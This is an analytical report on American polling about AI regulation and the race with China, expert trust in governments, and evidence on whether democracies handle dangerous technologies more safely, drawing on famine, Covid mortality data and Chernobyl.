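The Politico Poll most likely found a split because it asked about slowing down, while Change Research asked about rules. People can support rules because they believe good companies will cope with them and the country is unlikely to lose its lead, but slowing down sounds like choosing to lose. Respondents who feared for humanity and still didn't want to slow down weren't necessarily being inconsistent. Anyone who expects China to build the same dangerous system a few months later may think an American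 delay would add little safety.

Other pollsters have given people the case against regulation before asking what they want. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. People were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals before Congress to regulate AI. The program's director, Steven Kull, said the public is wary of government regulation but more wary of leaving AI unconstrained. This is better evidence than the answer to a bare question, because people who still support regulation after hearing a counterargument are less likely to change their minds when a campaign makes the same argument.

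Groups with a stake in the answer have also commissioned polls. The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians and other creative workers whose jobs AI threatens, paid for one such survey. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that respondents favored AI guardrails and copyright protection more than the belief that America should lead China in technology. Industry-friendly groups scrutinize such polls. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accused Blue Rose Research of asking leading questions and then treating respondents' 64% agreement as confirmation. ITIF also complained that the pollster emphasized the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and played down a nearly even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%)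 about AI's future.

That is a fair warning about any single poll, but it can't explain away the pattern across polls. Fox News and Quinnipiac University asked different questions, and both found large majorities for caution. They have no obvious shared interest in AI regulation, and Fox News uses one Democratic and one Republican polling firm for its surveys.

### Does mentioning China change the answer?

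Many opponents of strict AI rules argue that such rules would let China take the lead, so it matters whether that argument persuades people. To test this properly, a pollster would ask two random groups of 1,000 people whether they prefer careful or rapid development, mentioning China to only one group. A difference of more than about four percentage points would probably be due to the mention of China. None of the published reports on the polls above describes such an experiment.

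The closest substitute comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project. It asked people about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then asked the same question again. Support for letting Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. The poll had no comparison group, so the 14-point rise is only a rough sign of how far the argument can move opinion in one sitting. Some people may have changed their answer because being asked twice suggested that they should, and others may have kept their first answer to look consistent.

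Comparing separate polls suggests that mentioning China has a smaller effect. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page set of results with no named sponsor, covers an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September 2026. It asked whether they put safety or innovation first, without mentioning China. Safety was chosen by 76% and innovation by 12%, while 11% weren't sure. Among those who chose a side, 86% chose safety, compared with about 80% in the Fox News poll, which mentioned China. The six-point gap is small, and the polls also differed in wording, method and timing (nine months apart), so the true effect could be larger or close to zero.

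In 2019 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published a survey of American attitudes to AI, which includes GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. In a randomised experiment, they gave people different messages about a US–China arms race in AI, and concluded that anyone who wants to communicate its dangers also has to explain the policy trade-offs. The experiment compared messages about the rivalry, so it can't show how people would answer a safety question that didn't mention China. It also predates ChatGPT by several years.

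### Who cares most about leading

Age divides Americans on this more than party or sex does. Pew Research Center gives the breakdown:

| Group | Leading is extremely or very important | Leading is not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 26% | 36% |
| Aged 30–49 | 37% | 25% |
| Aged 50–64 | 51% | 16% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 11% |
| Men | 50% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 25% |
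| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 54% | 14% |
| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 34% | 29% |

Adults under 30 are the only group here in which more people dismiss US leadership in AI than strongly want it. RAND had found differences in the same direction by age and sex in 2025. In the Fox News poll, women, Democrats and voters under 30 were also the most likely to choose caution, though majorities in every group did.

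Young adults care less than older adults about the US leading in AI, even though they use AI far more than anyone else. Voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use it monthly, according to Balara. RAND found that, among people of the same age, those more familiar with AI were more likely to want the US to lead. A 25-year-old who uses AI a lot may therefore care more about leadership than a 25-year-old who doesn't, and still care less than most people over 65.

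Young people have also become more pessimistic about AI. In 2025, the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 who expected AI to improve society was 4 points larger than the share who expected it to do harm. In 2026 it was 13 points smaller, according to Public First's figures in Dahlkamp. Younger adults in many countries also view China more warmly, which could make an American defeat seem less alarming. Neither explanation has much direct evidence.

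Democrats and Republicans are closer on AI safety than on AI leadership. In the *Trump and AI* results, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to prioritize human control, workers and innovation, but that the parties differ on competing with other countries. They also differ on how urgent the danger is. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a September poll in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

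Some of this probably reflects who is president, which also seems to affect trust in the United States to regulate AI. Donald Trump's handling of AI has 31% approval and 67% disapproval. Democrats haven't gained much from that. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% said that neither could do a good job. AP-NORC (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.7 points among Republicans and 4.3 among Democrats, compared with 2.9 for all adults, but the gaps on pace and risk are far too large for that to matter.

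### Twelve per cent or fifty-one?

Willingness to give up America's lead in AI means less if people don't think America has one. In late June 2026, only 12% of adults in Pew's survey said the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI. Earlier that month, Public First had reported that 51% of Americans thought their country was leading. If Pew is right, many people who accepted the risk of losing the lead to China thought China already had it, and so were giving up little. They were giving up more if Public First is right.

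The results disagree about China as well as about the United States:

| | Pew Research Center | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| US ahead | 12% | 51% |
| China ahead | 36% | 24% |
| About equal | 18% | No figure reported |
| Not sure or don't know | 33% | 25% |
| Subject of the question | Which country is "more advanced" in developing AI | Which country leads in "AI capability and innovation", as press reports describe it |
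| Sample | 3,488 US adults | More than 18,000 people in 15 countries |
| Timing | 22–28 June 2026 | Results published on 15 June 2026 |

The Public First figures come from Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the same 51% and 24%. Public First, which published the poll as its own report, has no connection to Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic backs.

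Different answer options may explain part of the gap between the Pew and Public First results, but probably not all of it. Pew let people say that the two countries were about equal, while Public First's three reported shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for that answer. If the 18% who chose "about equal" in Pew's poll had all chosen the United States instead, the American share would have risen from 12% to 30%. If the "not sure" group had also shrunk to Public First's 25%, with all 8 points going to the United States, the American share would have reached 38%, still 13 points below Public First's 51%.

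The Chinese share is a bigger problem for this explanation. People who choose China when "about equal" is an option should still choose it when that option is removed, so China's share should stay at 36% or rise. But Public First's figure for China is 12 points lower. Something else must have led people to answer differently, or the two pollsters reached different kinds of people.

Pew draws on its American Trends Panel, which it recruits mainly by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. Public First's usual method is probably different. For a British poll that Google commissioned that spring, it ran an anonymous online survey and weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, region and social grade, according to Walkden's *New Polling for Google UK* (2026). If it did much the same in the United States, its respondents may have been keener on technology than the average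 American. Answers to another question hint at this. In the Politico Poll, which Public First also runs, 44% of respondents in April said AI was developing too quickly, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). The share was 63% in February in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and 64% in September in the AP-NORC poll. It seems unlikely that nearly a fifth of the country changed its mind in the spring and changed it back by autumn.

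A sample of technology enthusiasts would not explain the gap either. Pew Research Center found that 16% of people who use AI chatbots thought the United States was ahead, compared with 9% of those who don't. Even a sample made up entirely of chatbot users would have produced 16%, far below Public First's 51%. The shares among Republicans (17%) and men (18%) weren't much higher. If Public First interviewed an equal number of people in each country, it had about 1,200 Americans and a margin of error of about three points, which is too small for chance to explain the gap.

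The remaining possible explanations are the question's wording and whatever came before it. "Leading" in "innovation" may make people think of Silicon Valley, while "more advanced" may make them think of Chinese factories and robots. Constantin reports that Public First also asked which countries' models people trusted. Anyone who had just been thinking about ChatGPT might be more likely to say that America leads. However, in the same poll, Canadians chose China over the United States by 40% to 27%, and Britons did so by 44% to 26%. The wording would have had to affect Americans in particular, perhaps by appealing to national pride.

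Timing is unlikely to explain the difference between the two surveys. Public First published its results a week before Pew began interviewing, and Moonshot AI didn't announce Kimi-K3 until July, after both surveys.

Answer options, sampling and wording may each have contributed to the 39-point gap between the two polls. Working out how much each one mattered would require Public First's full American questionnaire and an experiment that gives each version of the question to a random half of one sample. In both polls, between a quarter and a third of Americans said they didn't know who is ahead.

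## Which governments do AI researchers trust, and why do many specialists favour democracies?

None of the large surveys of AI researchers includes a direct question about which government should lead in advanced AI. Researchers' answers to narrower questions show doubts about governments in general and a strong fear of authoritarian rulers using AI. A smaller number of specialists favour democratic leadership, arguing that democratic checks would catch mistakes and prevent abuses. Autocracies may have some advantages, chiefly in avoiding loss of control over AI.

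### What surveys of researchers have found

The closest survey evidence on AI researchers' trust in governments dates from September and October 2019, when 524 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, rated how much they trusted various institutions to shape AI in the public interest. About one in six of those who received an invitation took part. They gave high ratings to scientific and international organisations, middling ones to most Western technology companies, and low ones to national militaries and Chinese technology companies. The low ratings for militaries suggest that these researchers weren't simply siding with democracies, and distrusting a Chinese company isn't quite the same as distrusting the Chinese government.

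Many AI researchers are concerned about authoritarian use of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Of the 1,345 who rated a list of possible dangers over the next thirty years, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same share said this about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%) worried more people. The ratings don't separate how bad a danger would be from how likely it is. The question also specified authoritarian rulers, so respondents couldn't rate the same conduct by an elected government.

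Pew Research Center asked AI experts about only one democratic government, that of the United States. Between August and October 2024, according to Stanford HAI, it surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the country, whom it found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, report that 53% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 62% of the public. Yet more of the experts worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Among the experts, 55% also doubted that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. That figure was 60% for experts at universities and 39% for those in private business, though the two groups held similar views of the government.

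The experts answered while Joe Biden was president. In the same study, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats among the public lacked confidence in the government on AI. By March 2025, after Donald Trump's return, Republicans were the more trusting party. Experts' views may also have changed with the change of president.

The newest surveys mostly collect experts' predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian in its index, and the median expert expected little change.

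The forecast was gloomier if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. According to Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert then saw about a 25% chance that the number would reach four or more, which would mean that at least two of the eight democracies in today's top ten had become authoritarian. V-Dem already classes one of the eight, India, as an autocracy. Experts who gave higher forecasts argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. So some AI experts think that AI could damage the institutions that are supposed to make it safe.

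The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, received 362 responses to a survey of foreign-policy specialists between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report that only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. This result can't show whether respondents rated democratic institutions above others, because the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, covered regulators, courts and civic bodies "in different countries" in a single item. A respondent who thought American courts were coping and Chinese ones weren't had no way to say so. CFR also asked who was most likely to set global AI standards by 2035, but not who should. Of the 232 respondents who described their background, 84% were based in North America and only 17%, or about 40 people, worked mainly in AI or computer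 science.

### The argument for democratic leadership, step by step

The argument is easier to judge with all of its premises written out:

1. Before long, someone will build AI that gives its holder a large economic and military advantage.
2. The realistic leaders are the United States, with its allies, and China.
3. Whoever leads will make mistakes with AI, and the government in charge will be tempted to abuse it.
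4. Democratic checks expose and correct mistakes, and limit abuses, better than anything an autocracy has.
5. The leading democracies will keep those checks as AI becomes more powerful.
6. The world would therefore be safer if democracies were ahead in capability.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, focuses mainly on the advantage that AI would bring. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be militarily decisive and would give a dictator unprecedented power over his own people and everyone else's. He also thought a comfortable American lead would make AI safer to develop, because a country two years ahead could stop to fix a problem, which it might feel unable to do with a lead of only two months.

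Dario Amodei of Anthropic is more pessimistic about the technology. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy by itself, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to secure the supply of chips, slow its adversaries' access to them, and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize or entrench power, but he also listed democratic governments and AI companies. He wanted democracies to rule out using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda against their own citizens.

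Both men have money at stake, since Amodei's company sells AI and Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund built around it. That justifies checking their argument carefully, but not rejecting it.

Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state who directs Stanford's Hoover Institution, expects AI to go wrong at times. In a November 2025 interview, published in Stanford Engineering's *The future of emerging technologies*, she said, "I would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy". She argued that Congress would hold hearings and reporters would investigate, while China would hide the problem and lie about it, as she said it did with Covid-19. She gave this as one of her reasons for moving fast and regulating lightly.

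It is reasonable to prefer that mistakes happen where people can find out about them, but that preference doesn't justify light regulation. Suppose developers in each country create ten dangerous faults a year, and a democracy catches eight in time while an autocracy catches five. That leaves two uncaught faults in the democracy and five in the autocracy. If moving fast raises the democracy's total to 25 and it still catches 80%, it also has five left, and its advantage is gone. These numbers are invented, but they show that Rice's conclusion depends on how many extra mistakes speed creates. Hearings and investigations also reduce harm largely by leading to new rules, so a country determined to regulate lightly loses part of the benefit of scrutiny.

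### How democratic checks could make AI safer

The claim that democratic checks make AI safer combines several mechanisms, and each of them can fail in its own way:

| Mechanism | What it needs | Safety outcomes it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of errors | Insiders who can speak out, and failures small enough to learn from | Accidents |
| Removal of leaders | Fair elections, and voters who notice AI failures and blame the right people | Government abuse, accidents |
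| Legal limits on state use | Courts that find out about the use, and a government that obeys them | Government abuse |
| Open scientific criticism | Outsiders' access to the AI systems | Accidents, loss of control, misuse by outsiders |
| Credible promises to other states | Ways to verify compliance, and promises that outlast a change of government | Loss of control, accidents |

One argument for democracies is that they expose errors more readily. In a democracy, an engineer who notices a fault can tell a regulator, a legislator or a reporter. Publicity embarrasses whoever is responsible, and other developers learn to look for the same fault. An autocracy can prevent this by punishing the engineer, and its own leaders may then never learn of the fault. However, companies build most advanced AI, and companies in democracies can also keep secrets and discourage staff from talking.

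Exposure also works better for some disasters than for others. Forecasting Research reports that the median expert on the forecasting panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The panel thought errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks were the most likely causes. A country can learn from a disaster like that, but not from one that permanently ends people's control over AI, so exposure would reduce that danger only if smaller failures provided a warning first.

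An elected president who expects to lose office over an AI disaster has a reason to prevent one. A new president can also cancel a bad programme without admitting to having started it. But *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief and not for spending on preparedness. If people judge AI policy in the same way, elections will encourage governments to respond well to accidents but do little to encourage testing. Elections are probably more useful against a government that turns AI on its own citizens, because the victims can vote and have a strong reason to remove it.

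**Legal limits on state use.** Police who need a warrant have to persuade a judge before they watch someone, and a court may throw out evidence that they gathered illegally. AI makes such rules more important because it could weaken another check on governments, the reluctance of the people who carry out repression. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) stresses how much AI cuts the cost and labour of surveillance, and adds that historically authoritarian regimes aren't the only ones to expand it. A secret police force used to need thousands of people to listen to calls and read letters, and some of them would refuse or reveal what they were doing. Amodei similarly argues in his 2026 essay that rulers have always needed other people to carry out repression, and that AI could remove that need.

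However, courts can only judge what they know about. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) reports a warning from Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, that trade secret laws often shield governments' AI suppliers from public review. A democracy could therefore have excellent privacy law and still run a surveillance system that no judge has examined.

**Open scientific criticism.** Outside researchers can find faults that a developer missed or preferred not to look for, and once they publish, anyone can test the finding. Enow, then a master's student in public policy, argues in *The 30-Day problem* that Chinese researchers censor themselves to avoid political trouble. The essay doesn't measure this self-censorship, but the claim is plausible, especially for research on state surveillance. Research on whether a model follows its users' instructions is presumably less sensitive.

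Access to models complicates the comparison between the two countries. The leading American companies keep the parameters of their best models secret, while Chinese developers publish many of theirs, so outside scientists can often study a strong Chinese model more thoroughly than a strong American one. Publishing parameters also lets criminals remove a model's safeguards. But academic freedom helps less if researchers can't study the most important systems.

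**Credible promises to other states.** A government that promises to limit its AI work has to convince its rivals that it isn't cheating. Cheating in secret is riskier in a democracy, where legislators can demand documents and reporters can find people willing to leak them. Enow adds that democratic allies share technology and data because they trust each other's systems of government. But elections can make promises less durable. The United States, for example, left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, after a change of president.

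The most important promise may also be one between a democracy and an autocracy. Brandt and Segal report that more of CFR's respondents thought binding global rules would come from a US–China agreement than from any other route. Democratic checks might help Chinese leaders believe an American promise, but they would not help Americans believe a Chinese one. An agreement would need inspections or other verification, whichever country was ahead.

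### Why autocracies might do better

Rice concedes part of the case for autocracies in McMahon, *My interview with Condoleezza Rice*, where she calls authoritarians "often very efficient" but adds that most of them aren't benevolent. She was talking about government in general. Her claim about efficiency is easier to assess for AI if speed, long-term planning, control of companies and fear of losing power are considered separately.

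Enow illustrates the speed argument by imagining that China decides on a Monday to add a new model to its surveillance system and has it running nationwide by Friday. A democracy would first have to deal with privacy law, procurement rules and legislators. Some democratic governments appear to feel pressure to move quickly too: in January 2026 the Pentagon required the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of public release. But fast deployment does little for safety, because it spreads a faulty system as quickly as a good one. Enow herself gives the example of China's Covid-tracking apps, and blames their false positives for trapping millions of people in lockdowns with no good way to challenge the result.

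Speed is much more valuable when a government needs to stop something. If an AI system were slipping out of control, a government that could shut down every data centre immediately would be in a better position than one that had to wait for a court. Democracies can prepare by giving officials emergency powers in advance, and they sometimes move quickly already. In June 2026, for example, the US restricted Anthropic's models through an export-control directive. But that speed came from executive power, and the more a democracy relies on such orders, the less its courts and legislature contribute to the result.

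Some Chinese scholars make a version of the speed argument that doesn't depend on repression. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired the expert committee that issued China's governance principles for AI in 2019. One of the principles is "agile governance", under which regulators act early and keep adjusting the rules as they see the results, because the technology changes faster than legislation can. This is a sensible idea that democracies can use too. Enow recommends a similar approach for them, in which elected politicians would set broad limits and standing expert bodies would make quick technical decisions within those limits, subject to audit.

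Rulers who don't face elections can also plan further ahead, at least in principle. China's government published a national AI plan in 2017 with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, a period that includes three American presidential elections. Long-term planning makes AI safer only if safety is among the goals. The 2017 plan did call for laws and ethical standards, but its main aim was to make China a world leader in AI. Mistakes in a long-term plan can also go uncorrected for years if officials are afraid to say that it isn't working.

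The argument about companies is stronger. Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua, argued in the 2018 *Washington Post* essay *AI will spell the end of capitalism* that private ownership of AI would create a tiny class of data billionaires, and that public ownership could spread the gains. Many Western specialists share at least his worry about companies' power. Nearly 70% of CFR's respondents expected frontier AI companies to gain more political leverage from AI than any other kind of non-state actor, and most of the university experts in Pew's survey lacked confidence in companies. A government that can overrule companies can make them run a safety test even if it costs them months of sales.

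It can also force them to do something dangerous. Feng's proposal would take concentrated power away from companies and give it to the state, and in China no independent court or opposition party could then check how the state used it. Democracies have more trouble controlling companies, which can sue, lobby and threaten to move abroad. Feng and Xue also work under a government that punishes some kinds of criticism, so their published work may not reflect everything that Chinese scholars think.

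The last argument concerns loss of control. A ruling party that cares above all about staying in power has a strong reason to fear any system it can't switch off, because such a system would be a rival for power. It therefore shares everyone else's interest in preventing loss of control, even without pressure from voters or lawsuits. An elected leader who will be out of office in four years might pay less attention to a danger that builds slowly.

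The party still has to recognise the danger. Officials who fear delivering bad news may report that everything is under control, and an AI system that appears obedient may seem ideal to a government that doesn't trust its own staff. The fear of losing power also makes surveillance and censorship attractive. An autocracy could therefore be unusually careful about loss of control and unusually willing to use AI against its own people. In a comparison of all four safety outcomes, the first tendency would count in its favour and the second against it. How they balance depends on how likely loss of control is, which specialists disagree about a great deal.

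### Does the type of regime matter much?

Some specialists think other factors matter more than whether a government is democratic. One is possibly the pace of development, which competition between countries may increase. The forecasting panel estimated the chance, by 2050, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 1% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt.

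If those forecasts are about right, a race that speeds everyone up could do more harm than a democratic victory would do good. The forecasts don't prove this, because the rapid scenario describes a world with far more capable AI, which might be more dangerous however long it took to build. The panel also didn't estimate how the risk would change depending on which country led, so its numbers can't show that the leader doesn't matter.

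Another candidate is state capacity. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist best known for his writing on democracy, argued in *The Atlantic* in March 2020 that state capacity and trust in government would matter more than regime type in how well countries handled Covid-19. He wasn't writing about AI, but Rice uses the same example. An AI regulator needs engineers who can test a model and computers to test it on, and a free press can't supply either. But the press can reveal that a model is unsafe, which even a capable government might otherwise learn too late. A government that lacks capacity may get that warning in time and not know how to respond.

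Scott Veitch, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, goes much further, arguing that neither democratic nor authoritarian governments can hold autonomous AI to account. Law works by deciding whether a person's conduct was legal and threatening penalties if it wasn't. An AI agent isn't a legal person and doesn't fear penalties, so Veitch thinks its actions fall outside the law, a condition he calls "a-legality". As governments build AI into defence, tax and healthcare, they come to depend on something they can't fully direct. In his view, autocracies can't keep this problem outside their borders.

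The weak point in this argument is that law has always had to deal with harm from things that aren't people. Courts make owners pay for harm done by their dogs, for example. Most AI systems run in data centres that belong to companies, and governments can give those companies orders, as the US directive of June 2026 shows. Veitch's better examples are AI agents that run on blockchains, which are shared networks of computers that no single company operates. If a dangerous system had no owner and no off switch, an American judge and a Chinese official would be about equally helpless. One type of government could do better than the other only by stopping people from building or releasing such a system in the first place.

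## Have democracies handled other dangerous technologies more safely?

Democracies have usually admitted disasters sooner than autocracies, and fewer of their people have died in famines. It is much less clear that they have fewer accidents with dangerous technologies, and part of their advantage comes from wealth and state capacity.

Preventing accidents, admitting them and learning from them are different things. A government can have few accidents but hide them, or admit each one and still repeat it.

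### Natural disasters and famines

Natural disasters are a reasonable first comparison because politics affects how many people die in an earthquake, though not whether one happens. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), by the economist Matthew Kahn, examines disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths. A country with an income of $14,000 a head could expect about 1.8 deaths a year per million people, compared with 9.4 at $2,000 a head. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

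Costa (2012) notes in *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* that researchers have also linked lower inequality and less corruption to fewer deaths. Countries tend to have several of these advantages or none, so it is hard to isolate democracy's effect. The comparison also depends on accurate death counts. If autocracies undercount deaths more than democracies do, democracies do better than Kahn's data suggest.

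The boldest claim of this kind comes from the Nobel-winning economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that no functioning democracy, rich or poor, had ever suffered a famine. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) reproduces the passage. Sen reasoned that a government facing elections, opposition parties and a free press would face serious political consequences for letting people starve. He contrasted India, which has had no famine since independence on the scale of the one that killed about 3 million people in Bengal in 1943, with China, where famine killed tens of millions between 1958 and 1962. Chinese local officials had competed to report record harvests, and according to Sen, the country's leaders believed at the worst point that they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

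Critics of Sen's claim that no famine has occurred in a functioning democracy mostly accept that democracies tend to avoid famine, but reject the claim that they always do. In 1966 drought struck the Indian state of Bihar. Registered deaths exceeded the normal rate by 1 per thousand that year and 3.5 per thousand the next, according to *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007). In a state of about 50 million people, that would mean about 50,000 extra deaths and then 175,000, though the registers were poor and the true toll is uncertain. Whatever the toll, the politics fit Sen's theory badly. The central government at first refused to accept how severe the crisis was. The state government would not declare a famine before an election, and after it lost, the new government declared one. Most of the grain that reached Bihar came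 from the United States.

Plümper and Neumayer think it can be politically rational for a government not to relieve a famine. Relief costs everyone else money, through taxes or food prices, so a government may lose more support by helping a small group than by ignoring it. They predicted that democracies, where more people have political influence, would have fewer famine deaths but still some, and their analysis of 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000 supported this.

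Alex de Waal's *Famine in the Dark*, from the World Peace Foundation, compares famines with V-Dem's scores for freedom of expression, which run from 0 to 1. Most famines, especially the large ones, struck where the score was low. In a group of countries that scholars have studied closely, every famine at 0.5 or above killed fewer than 100,000 people, except the one in southern Sudan in 1988. Bihar would be another exception if its registers are right. De Waal attributes the outliers to governments too weak to act and to victims who counted for little politically. Malawi is arguably a case of government weakness. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin 2008) reports that the famine happened despite a free press and pluralistic institutions.

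Autocracies can prevent famine too. Crooked Timber describes Kenya, which wasn't a democracy, as the only African country to have avoided famine entirely since independence. This suggests that a competent government with a reason to act can prevent famine without elections. The example is consistent with Sen's argument, since he never said that every autocracy starves its people.

### Can anyone use autocracies' own figures?

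Researchers had an unusual chance to check governments' honesty during Covid-19, because most governments published the same statistic at the same time. The check uses excess deaths, which are the number of people who died of any cause minus the number expected from earlier years. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, took *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths up to September 2021 and split countries at the midpoint of V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index.

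| Deaths per 100,000 people | More democratic countries | More autocratic countries |
|---|---|---|
| Officially reported Covid-19 deaths | 116 | 39 |
| Estimated deaths missing from the official count | 51 | 152 |
| Total | about 167 | about 191 |

Autocracies did three times better than democracies on official death figures, but that advantage disappears when the deaths missing from those figures are included. After adjusting for income, age and other differences between countries, Knutsen and Kolvani found no clear link between democracy and total deaths.

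Many countries don't publish monthly death counts, so *The Economist* estimated their excess deaths with a statistical model whose 121 inputs included V-Dem's democracy scores. If the model picked up a link between autocracy and excess deaths in countries with good data, it would have raised its estimates for autocracies without good data. Knutsen and Kolvani acknowledge this and say the direction of any bias is unclear.

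A government can undercount Covid deaths without hiding them. Peru's count rose from 69,342 to 180,764 when it began to include people who had died without a positive test, and the first figure reflected a shortage of tests. Excess deaths also include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, adjusted for several such distortions and still found a larger gap between excess and official deaths in autocracies. They note that a government can understate deaths without inventing numbers by defining a Covid death narrowly. Some cases are hard to explain innocently. Belarus stopped publishing mortality data in June 2020, and hacked records later suggested that excess deaths were about 14 times the official Covid toll.

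Karlinsky and Shayo (2026), in *Manipulation of information in times of crisis*, collected death records from 134 countries and concluded that 45–55% of governments had misreported. The countries reported 5.08 million Covid deaths for 2020 and 2021, when the true number was about 12.47 million. Misreporting was worse where governments faced fewer constraints, but also in countries that held elections during the pandemic. Elections give leaders a reason to hide bad news, and courts, legislatures and reporters make it difficult to hide. A country that keeps its elections but loses its other checks might therefore report less honestly than people would expect of a democracy. The evidence is a correlation, and Karlinsky and Shayo did not claim causation, according to Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World’s Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*.

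Concealment can be dangerous in itself. *Information Manipulation and Repression* found that data manipulation across 83 Russian regions varied with the strength of local civil society and the opposition's share of seats in regional parliaments. It also found that misinformation made people less likely to follow the rules.

Official figures for economic growth can be checked in a similar way over a longer period. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared them with satellite records of light at night, which rises with economic activity and is hard to fake, for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that a true rate of 2% becomes 2.7% in an example from the Becker Friedman Institute’s summary of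 his research. The result held after adjustments for economic structure and level of development, since economies may differ in how much light a given amount of growth produces. The gap was also wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate.

Democracies can also over-report economic growth. Ho Fai Chan and his co-authors used night lights to study democracies alone and found that over-reporting came before rises in popular support. An overstatement of about 1% went with a 0.5% increase in the share of voters who intended to back the incumbent.

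Outsiders cannot count AI accidents by satellite. Researchers caught the Covid discrepancy because deaths are recorded separately in burial and population registers, but nobody keeps equivalent records of AI systems leaking data or making wrong decisions. Outsiders would therefore learn almost nothing from an autocracy's report of few AI accidents. Such a report would not be proof of many accidents either, since a government with a good record would have the same trouble convincing people.

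### Three nuclear accidents

Individual cases matter too, because statistics can't show how a warning gets lost. In 1983, tests of a Chernobyl-type reactor at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed Soviet engineers that inserting the control rods, which are supposed to shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The designers told other plants they would make changes, but made none. When operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency button on 26 April 1986, at the end of a badly run test, they did not know it could raise the reactor's power.

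After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, Soviet officials waited about 36 hours before evacuating Pripyat, the town beside the plant. They made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 km away had detected the radioactive dust. Doctors later recorded over 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who had been children or teenagers in the affected areas. Contaminated milk caused many of them, and a prompt warning could have kept children from drinking it.

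In August 1986 Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a detailed account of the Chernobyl accident that mostly blamed the operators. In 1992 an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency put far more of the blame on the reactor's design. Soviet engineers had already modified the other reactors of the same type by then, so they were learning from the accident while their government was still giving a misleading explanation of it.

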